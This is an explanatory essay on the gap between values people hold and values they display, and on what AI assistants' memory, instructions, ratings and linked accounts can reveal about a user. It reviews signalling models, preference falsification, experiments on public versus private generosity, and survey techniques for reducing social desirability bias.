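# Sincere and displayed values: what an AI assistant should learn from its user

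## The question and how an assistant learns about its user

The values people show to others are often the ones they hold, but not always. The difference now matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they keep information about each user and fit later answers to it. An assistant that stores "cares about the environment" may have recorded a principle the user lives by, or a description the user would like others to accept.

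Maya, a hypothetical user, has told her assistant that sustainability matters to her. She asks it to choose a fund for her pension, draft a post on climate for her colleagues, and complete a job application that software will score. None of these requests is unusual in late 2026. US users who link their financial accounts can ask ChatGPT about the make-up of their portfolio, but the feature cannot make trades or change retirement contributions, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, so Maya would have to place the order herself. She might be able to hand the job application to ChatGPT Work, which can carry out tasks while the user is away and has been able to act on some websites that require a login since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

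Maya could have written the same remark in any of three cases. She may be willing to choose the lower-carbon fund even if nobody ever learned of it. She may have picked up this way of talking from colleagues and be unwilling to pay a slightly higher fee for the fund. Or she may care and also enjoy her reputation for caring, in which case she has both a value and an image motive (the wish for others' good opinion).

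The tasks also have different audiences. Hardly anyone will see which pension fund she holds, apart from the assistant and perhaps a partner. Her colleagues will read the post, and perhaps her manager will too. The application goes to scoring software whose criteria she can only guess at, and a recruiter may read it afterwards. How the remark sounds matters a lot in the post and the application, but hardly at all in the pension choice, where the important things are where the money goes and what it earns.

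### Values, preferences and audiences

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and guide a person's life. If Maya values protecting nature, that will influence both how she travels and how she invests.

A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks one option over another in a particular choice. Maya may prefer fund A to fund B because A holds fewer oil companies or because A is cheaper, so a preference alone does not reveal a value. Yun and colleagues also separate values and preferences from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true. This distinction is useful in finance because Maya may value the climate, wrongly believe that fund A helps it, and so prefer a fund that does nothing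 for the climate.

A sincere value guides a person's choices even when no one whose opinion matters to them will know. For example, Maya moves her pension to a lower-carbon fund and tells no one. A displayed value is one that a person presents to others, whether or not they sincerely hold it, as when Maya writes "passionate about sustainability" at the top of her professional profile. Many people display values they sincerely hold.

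An audience is anyone or anything whose judgement the person expects. The scoring software is an audience for Maya's application because she writes with its score in mind, even though it has no opinion of her in any ordinary sense. The assistant can be an audience too. If Maya words a question about returns so as not to look greedy to ChatGPT, she is performing a little for ChatGPT. Even an imagined reader is an audience if Maya expects that reader to judge her, but someone who reads her messages without her knowledge is not.

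### The channels

Assistants learn about their users from instructions, saved memories, past conversations, ratings of answers and connected accounts. These sources differ mainly in how much the user has to do.

Instructions require the most effort from the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a custom instructions field where users write what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Gemini has a similar field, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says Gemini keeps the contents until the user deletes them. Maya could write in either field that she wants sustainable options first whenever she asks about money.

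When OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, they were a short list of notes. ChatGPT wrote a note during a conversation only when it had a strong cue, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement that recounts this history, concedes that the notes tended to become outdated and that the assistant forgot whatever it had not written down. Claude also accepts requests to "remember this".

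Since then, most of the change has been in how assistants use past conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds memories from a user's chat history without the user asking it to remember anything. A more capable version followed in June 2026. OpenAI distinguishes between instructions about how to respond, stated preferences ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, where a fact such as living near San Francisco affects what is relevant. The process also revises memories over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Software can use the trip's end date to make that change, but Maya's interest in sustainability has no end date, and she might never think to mention it if it faded.

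Claude now works in a comparable way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves individual topics while the user is still chatting, and this memory is on by default for free and paid personal plans. Gemini draws what Google calls "personalised insights" from earlier chats. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reported that this setting is also on unless the user opts out. However, Google names consent as its legal basis for the Memory feature where European Union or UK data protection law applies.

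The products treat sensitive subjects differently. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics. If a user opts in, a notice appears each time Claude saves something on such a topic. Gemini, when its memory is on, may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information if the user has shared it. Maya's remark is close to the boundary of what Claude stores by default. "I like products that last" is an everyday preference, while "I want fossil fuels gone" is arguably politics, so whether Claude stores the same underlying value could depend on how she phrased it.

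Memory also carries a remark from one setting into another. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that ordinary chats and Cowork, its tool for handing Claude whole tasks, would share one memory. Suppose Maya first said that sustainability matters to her while polishing the post for her colleagues, and some weeks later the remark is available when she asks about her pension. Unless the software stored the occasion along with the words, a sentence she shaped for her colleagues now reads as guidance on her savings. Claude's projects offer a partial barrier, since each has its own memory and the user can turn off sharing between that memory and the rest of the account.

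Ratings of answers are a weaker source of information about any one person. When a Gemini user sends feedback with activity-saving off, Google collects it with up to 24 hours of surrounding chats, and trained staff review it. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and uses it to improve its products in general. If activity-saving is on, Google also adds the feedback to the saved record that it may use for personalisation, depending on region and settings. ChatGPT offers a more personal kind of rating, because users can mark a remembered source as relevant or irrelevant to a reply. Either kind of rating is hard to interpret as evidence of a user's values. For example, Maya may give the climate post a thumbs-up because she agrees with it or because she expects her colleagues to like it.

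Connected accounts supply records that the user made for some other purpose. A Gemini user can link Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps, Search, YouTube and Wallet, among others. Google uses this data to learn about the user and the people around them, for example by inferring interests, relationships and places visited from a photo library (Google, *About personalization with Connected Apps*). On 23 November 2026, Google extended this to its search engine by inviting users to connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*).

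Financial records are the records most relevant to Maya's pension. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a test version for paying US subscribers that reads up to two years of bank and card transactions and cannot move money. It also cannot see investment holdings, according to *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026). So Claude could find Maya's train tickets and her donation to a wildlife charity, but would have to ask which fund she holds now. ChatGPT can display her holdings if her provider shares them. It also keeps "financial memories", which are goals and obligations the user has mentioned, such as saving for a car. ChatGPT can therefore compare what Maya has said about her money with what she has done with it.

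### Which channels the user knows to be watched

Maya knows she is addressing the assistant when she fills in an instruction field or tells it to remember something. Because of this, what she says there is the best guide to what she wants the assistant to do. For the same reason, it may also express values she wants to display, just as people answering surveys lean towards answers others will approve of.

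Conversation is less clear-cut. She knows that the software reads each message in order to reply. She may not know that a passing remark can become a lasting note. Syracuse University thought the point worth spelling out after Anthropic gave all Claude users memory in March 2026: Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory* told readers that Claude was building a picture of them "quietly, in the background". (At that time Claude wrote a running summary after each chat, a method that Anthropic has since replaced for most users.)

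People may also read the conversation. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. On Claude's plans for organisations, an employer's account owners can export chats, including "incognito" chats that don't appear in the user's own history. If Maya fills in her job application on her present employer's account, her employer could read it. Whether the employer is an audience, in the sense above, depends on Maya having thought of this.

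All three companies let users see what the assistant has stored, though some show it more completely than others. Anthropic lists, by topic, everything that Claude remembers. ChatGPT shows a summary and sometimes a list of sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not include every factor behind an answer. Once Maya can read and edit her file, she can also change it to fit how she chooses to describe herself, which the raw conversations reflected less closely.

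Private chats can also tilt an assistant's memory toward the values its user displays. ChatGPT and Gemini have temporary chats and Claude has incognito ones, and none of them feeds the assistant's memory. If Maya saves her doubts for those chats ("honestly, would the green fund cost me much?"), the assistant will remember only what she was content to put on the record. Once Claude has used linked bank accounts in a chat, its design also keeps that chat out of memory and later searches. This protects her privacy, but it means that evidence from her spending does not build up alongside her statements.

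Maya is least likely to have had the assistant in mind when she created the data in her connected accounts. She chose to link them, so the access isn't secret. But Claude's finance feature only appeared in November 2026, and on the day she links her card, nearly everything Claude reads will date from before she could have expected it to look. After that, she knows Claude can see new transactions, though she may forget. Google notes that Gemini will also have access to data added to a connected app later.

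Even the older records include things Maya did with an audience. She wrote her emails to somebody, and she may have made the charity donation at a colleague's fundraiser. Her card payments for cheap flights are closer to unwatched behaviour, but they reflect her budget as much as her values.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

Maya's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what anyone, including a well-informed assistant, can know about her values from what she says and does. The evidence includes what today's systems can infer from her chats, as well as what surveys and purchases can show. The second is which of her values the assistant should act on. The answer depends on what an assistant owes its user and the people its work affects.

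Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Even if the assistant had conclusive evidence that Maya would not give up any of her pension for the climate, and that she badly wants her colleagues to think she would, it would still be unclear which fund to suggest, given that she brought up sustainability herself, and how green to make the post. And even if people generally agreed that an assistant should serve the values its user would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, Maya's assistant could still be unable to determine which fund satisfies that rule.

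More data helps only with the question of evidence, and collecting it can make the other question harder. An assistant with access to two years of Maya's card payments could check whether she lives by the values she professes, but she may have linked the card just to keep track of her bills.

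## Holding a value and wanting to be seen holding it

A person may hold a value or not, and may show it or not, which gives four cases: open conviction (holding and showing), pretence (showing without holding), concealment (holding without showing) and neither. Maya has told her assistant that sustainability matters to her, so her case is either open conviction or pretence. Many people are harder to classify than these labels suggest.

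A chef who runs a vegan restaurant has good reason to exaggerate her commitment to veganism, because her living depends on customers believing in it. If she also eats no meat when she travels alone in places where nobody knows her, she both holds the value and wants to be seen holding it. The money doesn't make her value insincere, but it does make her menu poor evidence of it.

A person can pretend to hold a value without lying. A manager may tell new staff that he values candour, and believe it, but then give poor appraisals to anyone who contradicts him. Psychologists use the term "self-deceptive enhancement" for a flattering account of oneself that one believes. The manager's claim is still pretence because candour does not guide what he does, but asking him whether he was being honest would not reveal it.

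A person can also hold a value and conceal it. A trader might give a tenth of his salary to malaria charities but laugh along when his colleagues mock do-gooders. They would call him callous, though his bank records would show the donations. Whether he conceals the value depends on the audience, since he may talk openly about his giving with his sister.

The last case, in which a person neither holds a value nor displays it, can also fool an observer. A man has no interest in the climate and never claims any. He has no car and has never flown, because he can't afford either. An assistant that read his bank records would see a very low-carbon life and could mistake it for concern about the climate.

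### Sincere and image-driven at once

The four cases say nothing about motive. The chef, like Maya, may both hold her value and enjoy being admired for it.

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled how the two motives combine. If no money is involved, a person's net benefit from a good act is the act's value to her in itself, minus the burden of doing it, plus what she gains in other people's eyes. That gain is the visibility of the act multiplied by the change in what observers infer about her, and it counts for more if she cares more about her image. Visibility covers the chance that anyone notices, how many people hear about it and how long they remember. Observers can't see how much she values the act itself, so they have to infer it from whether she acts, and she knows this.

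As a simplified example, suppose an office organises a river clean-up on a Saturday. Taking part has some intrinsic worth *v* to each employee, and *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everybody loses 0.7 by giving up the morning. The weight on image, *k*, combines visibility with concern for reputation and is the same for everyone. If nobody will ever know who came, *k* is 0 and only employees with a *v* of at least 0.7 turn up. They make up 30% of the office, and their average *v* is 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1.

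Now suppose that colleagues will know who came. There will be some cut-off, *t*, above which people come. Those who come have values between *t* and 1, so observers put their average at (*t* + 1)/2. Those who stay at home have values between 0 and *t*, with an average of *t*/2. Coming therefore raises the observers' estimate of a person by

(*t* + 1)/2 − *t*/2 = 1/2

wherever the cut-off lies. Multiplying by the weight on image gives *k*/2, and an employee comes if *v* − 0.7 + *k*/2 is at least 0. With *k* = 0.4 the image term is 0.2, so the cut-off falls to 0.5. Half the office comes, and the average *v* of those who come is 0.75.

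| Weight on image (*k*) | Lowest *v* that comes | Share who come | Average *v* of those who come | Average *v* of those who stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

More people come when their colleagues will know, but coming is then weaker evidence that someone cares a lot. Once *k* reaches 1.4, everyone comes, so we can't infer from attendance how much anyone cares.

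Of every 100 employees at *k* = 0.4, 30 would have come unseen and 20 come only because others will know. Those 20 have a *v* between 0.5 and 0.7, so they care about the river at least as much as the average employee, and it would be unfair to call them frauds. They just don't care enough to give up a Saturday morning for it. If the clean-up took an hour and had a cost of only 0.4, all 20 would come unseen. Whether a value guides people's unseen choices depends partly on how much they must give up. Maya, likewise, might accept a slightly higher fee for a lower-carbon fund but refuse a much higher one.

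The other 30 receive the image term as well. It makes their morning more pleasant without changing what they do.

Bénabou and Tirole divide the gain in image into honour and stigma. Honour is how far the average *v* of those who come is above the average for the whole office, and stigma is how far the average *v* of those who stay at home is below it. When the cut-off is 0.7, honour is 0.35 and stigma is 0.15. When it is 0.5, both are 0.25. They always add up to 1/2 here, but only because *v* is uniform. If most employees cared a lot and only a few did not, staying at home would look worse as attendance rose, since only those who cared least would still be at home. If employees gave enough weight to image, the same office could settle into a norm of everybody coming or nobody coming. So the staff of one workplace could appear much greener than the staff of another even if both cared equally.

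The example also assumes that everybody cares equally about image, so observers who know *k* can correct for it. Anyone who came when *k* was 0.4 has a *v* of at least 0.5. In a real office, someone with a *v* of 0.55 who craves approval may come, while someone with a *v* of 0.65 who is indifferent to approval stays home. Attendance then no longer sorts people by how much they care about the river. Bénabou and Tirole show that extra publicity has diminishing returns in this case, because observers increasingly attribute good acts to image-seeking. Paying volunteers would cause a similar problem, because colleagues could no longer tell whether someone had come for the river or the money.

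### Effort for charity, in public and in private

A laboratory experiment at Princeton called Click for Charity tested the effects of an audience and of payment. The 161 undergraduates raised money by alternately pressing the X and Z keys for up to five minutes. Each pair of presses earned one cent at first and progressively less later on. The experimenters randomly assigned students to raise money for either the American Red Cross or the National Rifle Association (NRA). In a survey of Princeton students, 92% identified with the Red Cross and 72% viewed the NRA negatively.

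At the end, students in the public condition had to tell the others in the room which charity they had worked for and how much they had raised. Students in the private condition worked anonymously. In each condition, some randomly chosen students also earned for themselves the same amount as they raised, and those in the public condition had to announce this too.

Students working for the Red Cross without pay averaged 517 pairs of presses in private and 900 in public. Pay raised the private average to 737, but the public average with pay was 814, not significantly different from the public average without it. This fits the model, since a student who announces that she earned money from her good deed gets less credit for it.

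Students were not working harder in public just to show how fast they could type, because the unpaid averages for the NRA did not differ significantly between public and private. Nor had they reached their top speed, since 26 other students whom the experimenters paid well just to press keys averaged 1,290 pairs.

The 517 pairs completed in private overstate how much the students sincerely cared about the charity, because those who worked privately and unpaid for the NRA still managed about 325. Some of the effort probably came from a feeling that they had agreed to take part and ought to do something. The difference between the two charities is a better measure. After allowing for pay, working for the Red Cross instead of the NRA added about 179 pairs in private and 498 in public. So the students did care which charity they were helping when nobody would know, but the choice of charity made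 nearly three times as much difference when they had to announce it. Pressing keys for five minutes takes very little effort, though, and the proportions could be quite different for a more demanding good deed.

The experimenters also ran a version at a gym at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where people cycled for charity. Pay made them cycle further in a private room but had no effect when others could see them. This evidence is weaker because the experimenters introduced pay partway through the campaign instead of assigning it at random.

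When Switzerland introduced postal voting, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Bénabou and Tirole report the economist Patricia Funk's finding that overall turnout did not rise and that turnout in small communes fell. If voters had cared only about the result and the inconvenience, more of them should have voted once it became easier.

An audience encourages the behavior it admires. *Paying in public*, an experiment on the payment app Venmo, found that participants would pay roughly $0.44 to $0.55 less for the average item when their friends could see the payment, which would make sense if they wanted to look frugal. The groups had only 33 to 53 people each and the result was of borderline significance, so it may not replicate. Still, Maya might keep quiet about what her green fund costs if she moved to an office where people brag about low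 fees.

### Hiding a view under pressure

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this kind of misrepresentation preference falsification. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. They falsify their preference when the two differ. This often involves both concealment and pretence, as when someone who loathes the government cheers at its parades.

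In Kuran's model, a person weighs reputation and integrity when choosing which side to support publicly. Reputation is the rewards and punishments others give her for taking a side, and the rewards grow with the number of people who publicly support that side. Integrity suffers more the further her public position is from her private one. Her wish for a particular political outcome does not enter the calculation, because one voice among millions will hardly affect who governs. Kuran's observers reward the side she takes, whatever they suspect about her reasons, whereas Bénabou and Tirole's observers give credit for what they infer about her character.

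Small differences in courage can produce large differences in what people say. Suppose that ten colleagues all privately think their firm's climate pledge is empty. One will say so whatever happens, a second will say so once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten soon speak. If the first person were slightly more timid and also waited for somebody else to begin, nobody would speak. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but a visitor would come away with opposite impressions.

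Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of Iran's monarchy, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. As the opposition grew, many of his supporters changed sides, though some stayed loyal even after his fall, at great risk. Kuran argued that those who privately favoured the Shah most switched last, because they found it hardest to pretend otherwise. But he was explaining events after the fact, and it is hard to reconstruct what Iranians privately thought in 1977.

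For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. The average man knew about half of the others in his group. An anonymous survey measured the men's private opinions, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how the rest of their group had answered, and about three-quarters underestimated how many had agreed.

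Next, the researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the app, and hearing it raised that share by 9 percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%.

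When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 16% of the men who had heard the figure reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. Reports of a wife having an interview were also more common, at 6% compared with 1%. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs. In a separate experiment with about 300 female job-seekers, 33% of those told about the level of support among Saudi men chose a better-paid job outside the home over a similar one at home, compared with 18% of those not told.

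Little of the men's stated support for women's work came from giving the researchers the answer they thought a university would like. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, Bursztyn and colleagues found 82% support when they asked directly and 80% when they used a method that hides each man's individual answer. The figure the men heard was meant to change only what they believed others thought, but it may also have changed some men's own opinions. The researchers did not ask for those opinions again afterwards, but the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start.

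The men could have misjudged one another through silence alone, without anyone pretending to oppose women's work. In a further survey, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who rarely discussed it misjudged the others most. The misjudgement may also depend on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, found much the same underestimation on the original topic but markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family.

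An assistant that knew these men only from what they said in front of one another would have got most of them wrong.

### When the audience is oneself

People also judge themselves, and may do good partly to think well of themselves, which economists call self-signalling. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the mathematics of their model also applies to this case. People remember what they did more easily than why they did it, so they later infer what kind of person they are from their past acts. The weight on image then depends on how likely someone is to forget her reasons and how much she will later care what kind of person she is.

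So *k* may never quite be 0. An employee with a *v* of 0.6 might go down to the river on her own, tell nobody, and still be acting for an observer, herself next year. Observing themselves also gives people a reason to avoid situations that would test them. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana, Jason Kuang and Roberto Weber in which participants could choose not to find out how their decisions affected someone else. Many who might otherwise have seemed altruistic preferred not to know and then chose selfishly.

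In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about the consequences for others. Indifference can't explain people who are generous when they have to know the consequences and selfish when they can avoid knowing, though some participants may not have cared.

Self-signalling and excuse-making can have opposite effects on behaviour. Regner and Matthey (2021), in *Actions and the Self*, compared the two in a game in which one player decides how much money to return to another who has trusted them with some. They varied the probability that the decision would take effect. When it probably won't, the player can feel generous at little expected cost, so self-signalling predicts that they will choose to return more. The same uncertainty also gives them an excuse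 to keep the money. The results indicated that self-deception was common.

Bénabou and Tirole also cite an anonymous car survey of about 1,300 people that is closer to Maya's situation. Asked what mattered to them in a car, people put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom. Asked what mattered to their neighbours, they reversed the order. Car dealers, who see what people buy, gave answers in between, which suggests that the respondents flattered themselves a little and were a little unfair to their neighbours.

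A value that someone keeps up to win her own approval can still be sincere, but it may be fragile. Maya might choose a fund with "sustainable" in its name, feel good about it for years and never check which companies it invests in.

### Whether all talk of values is display

A sceptic could argue from all this evidence that people talk about values only to look good. Students worked much harder for the Red Cross when they had an audience, and according to Bénabou and Tirole, typically fewer than 1% of donations are anonymous. In a survey of 1,452 students at two American universities, reported in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, 88% admitted pretending to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically.

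These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Most people have no particular reason to hide their gifts, so a donor who leaves her name might well have given anonymously too. Students could answer yes if they had pretended even once in their lives, so the 88% would include someone who is sincere nearly all the time.

Comparing public and private statements directly is more useful. For *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, how far they agreed with statements on topics such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues. Braghieri promised some students anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow participants might see their answers along with their names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students regarded as acceptable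 on campus, a real but modest shift. It was larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals, who presumably had less to hide.

Braghieri then tested how well the answers predicted the students' backgrounds and their behaviour in tasks with real money at stake. Public answers carried 25% to 50% less information than private ones. (Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, gives the published study's figure as 30% to 50%.) The public answers therefore kept at least half of the information in the private ones, when they should have carried almost none if talk of values were only display.

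The sceptic's logic also has a problem. Employees gain credit for coming to the river clean-up because those who come care more, on average, than those who don't. If *v* were 0 for the whole office and everyone knew it, attending would impress nobody, so there would be no point in coming for show. Observers can be mistaken, as the men in Riyadh were about one another, so we can't tell from this argument how many people hold any particular value, but it does make it likely that some people hold some values.

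Some unseen acts may also be displays, put on for oneself or driven by a desire for status that the person is unaware of. But if a sceptic counts every possible act as display, no observation could count against the sceptic's claim, and the word "display" stops being useful. It would no longer distinguish the chef who avoids meat when she is alone abroad from the manager who praises candour and punishes it, a difference that matters to anyone about to disagree with that manager.

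## Social desirability bias and the methods that reduce it

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. The students in Santa Barbara showed it by shifting their answers towards campus opinion when they thought others might see them. The bias leads people to claim good deeds they haven't done and to deny bad ones they have. It differs from forgetting whether one voted, and from overstating what one would pay for something when no money is at stake.

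*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias as the result of a trade-off. A respondent has a true answer and an idea of what people like her think one ought to say. If the two differ, she weighs her dislike of misreporting against the consequences of breaking the norm. These may be material, such as a fine or the loss of a benefit, or they may be other people's poor opinion. They may also include the discomfort of admitting something that damages her self-image, which she can feel even when she is certain that nobody will trace the answer to her.

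### Scales that try to detect it

Psychologists have long tried to measure how prone each person is to this bias so that they can correct the person's other answers. According to *Impression management in daily life*, they developed more than a dozen scales, and the most popular was the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960. It has 33 true-or-false statements about conduct that most people approve of but few manage all the time. People who claim to manage nearly all of it score high, which psychologists took as a sign of wanting approval.

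The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided flattering answers into two kinds. In impression management, people deliberately shape what others think of them. Self-deceptive enhancement is sincere, as with the manager who believed that he valued candour. Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding has 20 statements for each kind, which people rate from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). In the usual scoring, only the most extreme answers earn a point. The impression management half includes "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught." An applicant who denies speeding when she knows she does it should score on this half. The self-deceptive enhancement half covers claims such as having an unfailing memory or unusual control over events.

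However, some people really do obey the law when nobody is looking, and they score the same on the scale as people who lie about it. Critics of the scales therefore argue that high scores partly reflect actual good conduct. In an earlier meta-analysis, Brian Connelly and Luye Chang compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by people who knew them, and concluded that scores on Paulhus's inventory reflected real traits more than a habit of self-flattery. But friends also flatter, so the comparison may have made the self-descriptions look more accurate than they were.

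Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, compared people's scores on these scales with their behaviour. They pooled 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had filled in a scale and also played a game that measures generosity, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. They reasoned that high scorers should give more than others if the scales measure real goodness, and less if they measure boasting. The correlation between scores and generosity was 0.04, so the scores accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in generosity. The correlation was 0.07 in games with imaginary money and 0.02 in games with real money, so some high scorers may be generous only when it costs them nothing.

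This result supports the critics only weakly, but it doesn't vindicate the scales either. If people who exaggerate are on average as generous as everybody else, a scale that measured pure exaggeration would also have a correlation near zero with generosity, so the result is weaker evidence against the boasting interpretation than Lanz and colleagues suggest. Sharing a small sum in a laboratory is also very different from not gossiping or not speeding. Still, the scales were supposed to identify people who fake their answers, and *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring Be Identified Through Different Traces Under Faking?* notes that they often fail at that too. If an assistant gave Maya such a scale, it couldn't tell from a high score whether to believe her less.

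### Hiding the individual answer

Other methods are meant to make honest answers safe. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them, but never which ones. Suppose 18% of a large firm's employees say, when asked directly, that its climate pledge is a waste of money. Researchers then give a random half of the staff four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the average count is 2.1. The other half get the same four plus "I think our climate pledge is a waste of money", and their average is 2.4. Because the halves were chosen at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 2.1 to both averages. The extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, so about 30% of the staff hold the view, 12 percentage points more than said so when asked directly.

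This works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they respond to the other four. It doesn't hide the answer of anyone who counts all five. It also can't correct for self-deception, since people still know which statements they are counting.

The national survey of Saudi men used this method and found almost no concealment. In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, the direct question and the list gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had let the money decide their vote. People seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but not that it had decided how they voted.

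List experiments are also very imprecise, because only half of the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a typical list experiment with 2,000 people has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval around the firm's 30% would run from about 22% to 38%. With 500 employees it would run from about 14% to 46%, and the researchers could no longer be confident that anyone had hidden anything. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

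Randomised response uses a coin. Each employee tosses one in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" whatever they think. Suppose that 60 out of 100 say yes. About 50 of them got tails and had to, so the other 10 are truthful answers from the 50 people who got heads. The estimate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. In general, if *y* is the share who say yes and *p* is the share who hold the view, then

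*y* = 1/2 + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*y* − 1.

The estimate can be badly wrong if even a few people disobey the coin. An employee who likes the climate pledge may not want to say that it is a waste of money just because she got tails. If 10 of the 50 who got tails say "no" instead, only 50 people say "yes" and the estimate falls from 20% to zero. Bursztyn and colleagues report that some real applications have produced negative estimates. They also cite experiments by Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann in which more than 79% of participants said they had understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the technique to keep them anonymous. Elaborate precautions can themselves make people worry that answering is risky.

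### Why an assistant can't use these methods on one person

Both methods estimate the share of a group that holds a view, not whether a particular person holds it. In the coin example, all 20 people who hold the view say yes, but so do 40 who don't hold it and got tails. A yes from one employee therefore raises the chance that she holds the view only from one in five to one in three. In the list experiment, someone who counts three statements may or may not be including the sensitive one.

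An assistant needs to know about one person. If Maya answered the same question repeatedly for ChatGPT, with a fresh coin toss each time, it would soon work out what she thinks, because somebody who holds the view never says no. But she would then lose her reason to be candid, because she can answer candidly only while her own view stays uncertain to whoever is asking.

An assistant can at least use a group figure to estimate how often people conceal a view. Suppose 30% of employees hold the view, 18% admit it, and nobody admits it falsely. Of every 100 employees, 82 deny the view and 12 of those hold it. That is about one in seven of those who deny it, but the assistant can't tell from these figures which ones they are.

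Careful wording is a simpler method that an assistant can use in a conversation with one person. A question can begin with a short remark that people differ, so that no answer seems shameful. An assistant might say to Maya, "Some people want their pension to reflect their views on the climate, and others mainly want a good return. Which is closer to you?" Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping the remark under 25 words and avoiding adjectives such as "responsible". They call the evidence for the technique mixed, and warn that a heavy-handed remark can draw attention to how sensitive the question is.

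Another option is to ask Maya what her friends think, in the hope that she will describe herself without meaning to. This depends on her knowing her friends' views and holding the same ones. The men in Riyadh misjudged one another's views, so their answers would have been badly misleading.

### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment up to the end of 2017, published or not, and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same subjects. Direct questions gave estimates about 4 percentage points lower on average where researchers expected under-reporting, and about 12 points higher where they expected over-reporting.

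| Topic | Expected direction | Direct minus list, in points | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Under-reporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting | Over-reporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Under-reporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
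| Support for an authoritarian regime | Over-reporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |

Nearly a third of the over-reporting experiments were about authoritarian regimes, and people who answer such questions may fear prison more than disapproval. The near-zero results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues. Either people are fairly open about these attitudes or the list didn't make them feel safe enough to reveal more. In addition, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth despite its bias.

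Later reviews also found that people admit to more when asked using lists. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* covers 246 comparisons and found that people were 8.9 percentage points more likely to select a sensitive item in a list than to admit to it directly. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, analysed 303 estimates and also found an average improvement, but the results varied too much for them to be confident that the method would work in the next study.

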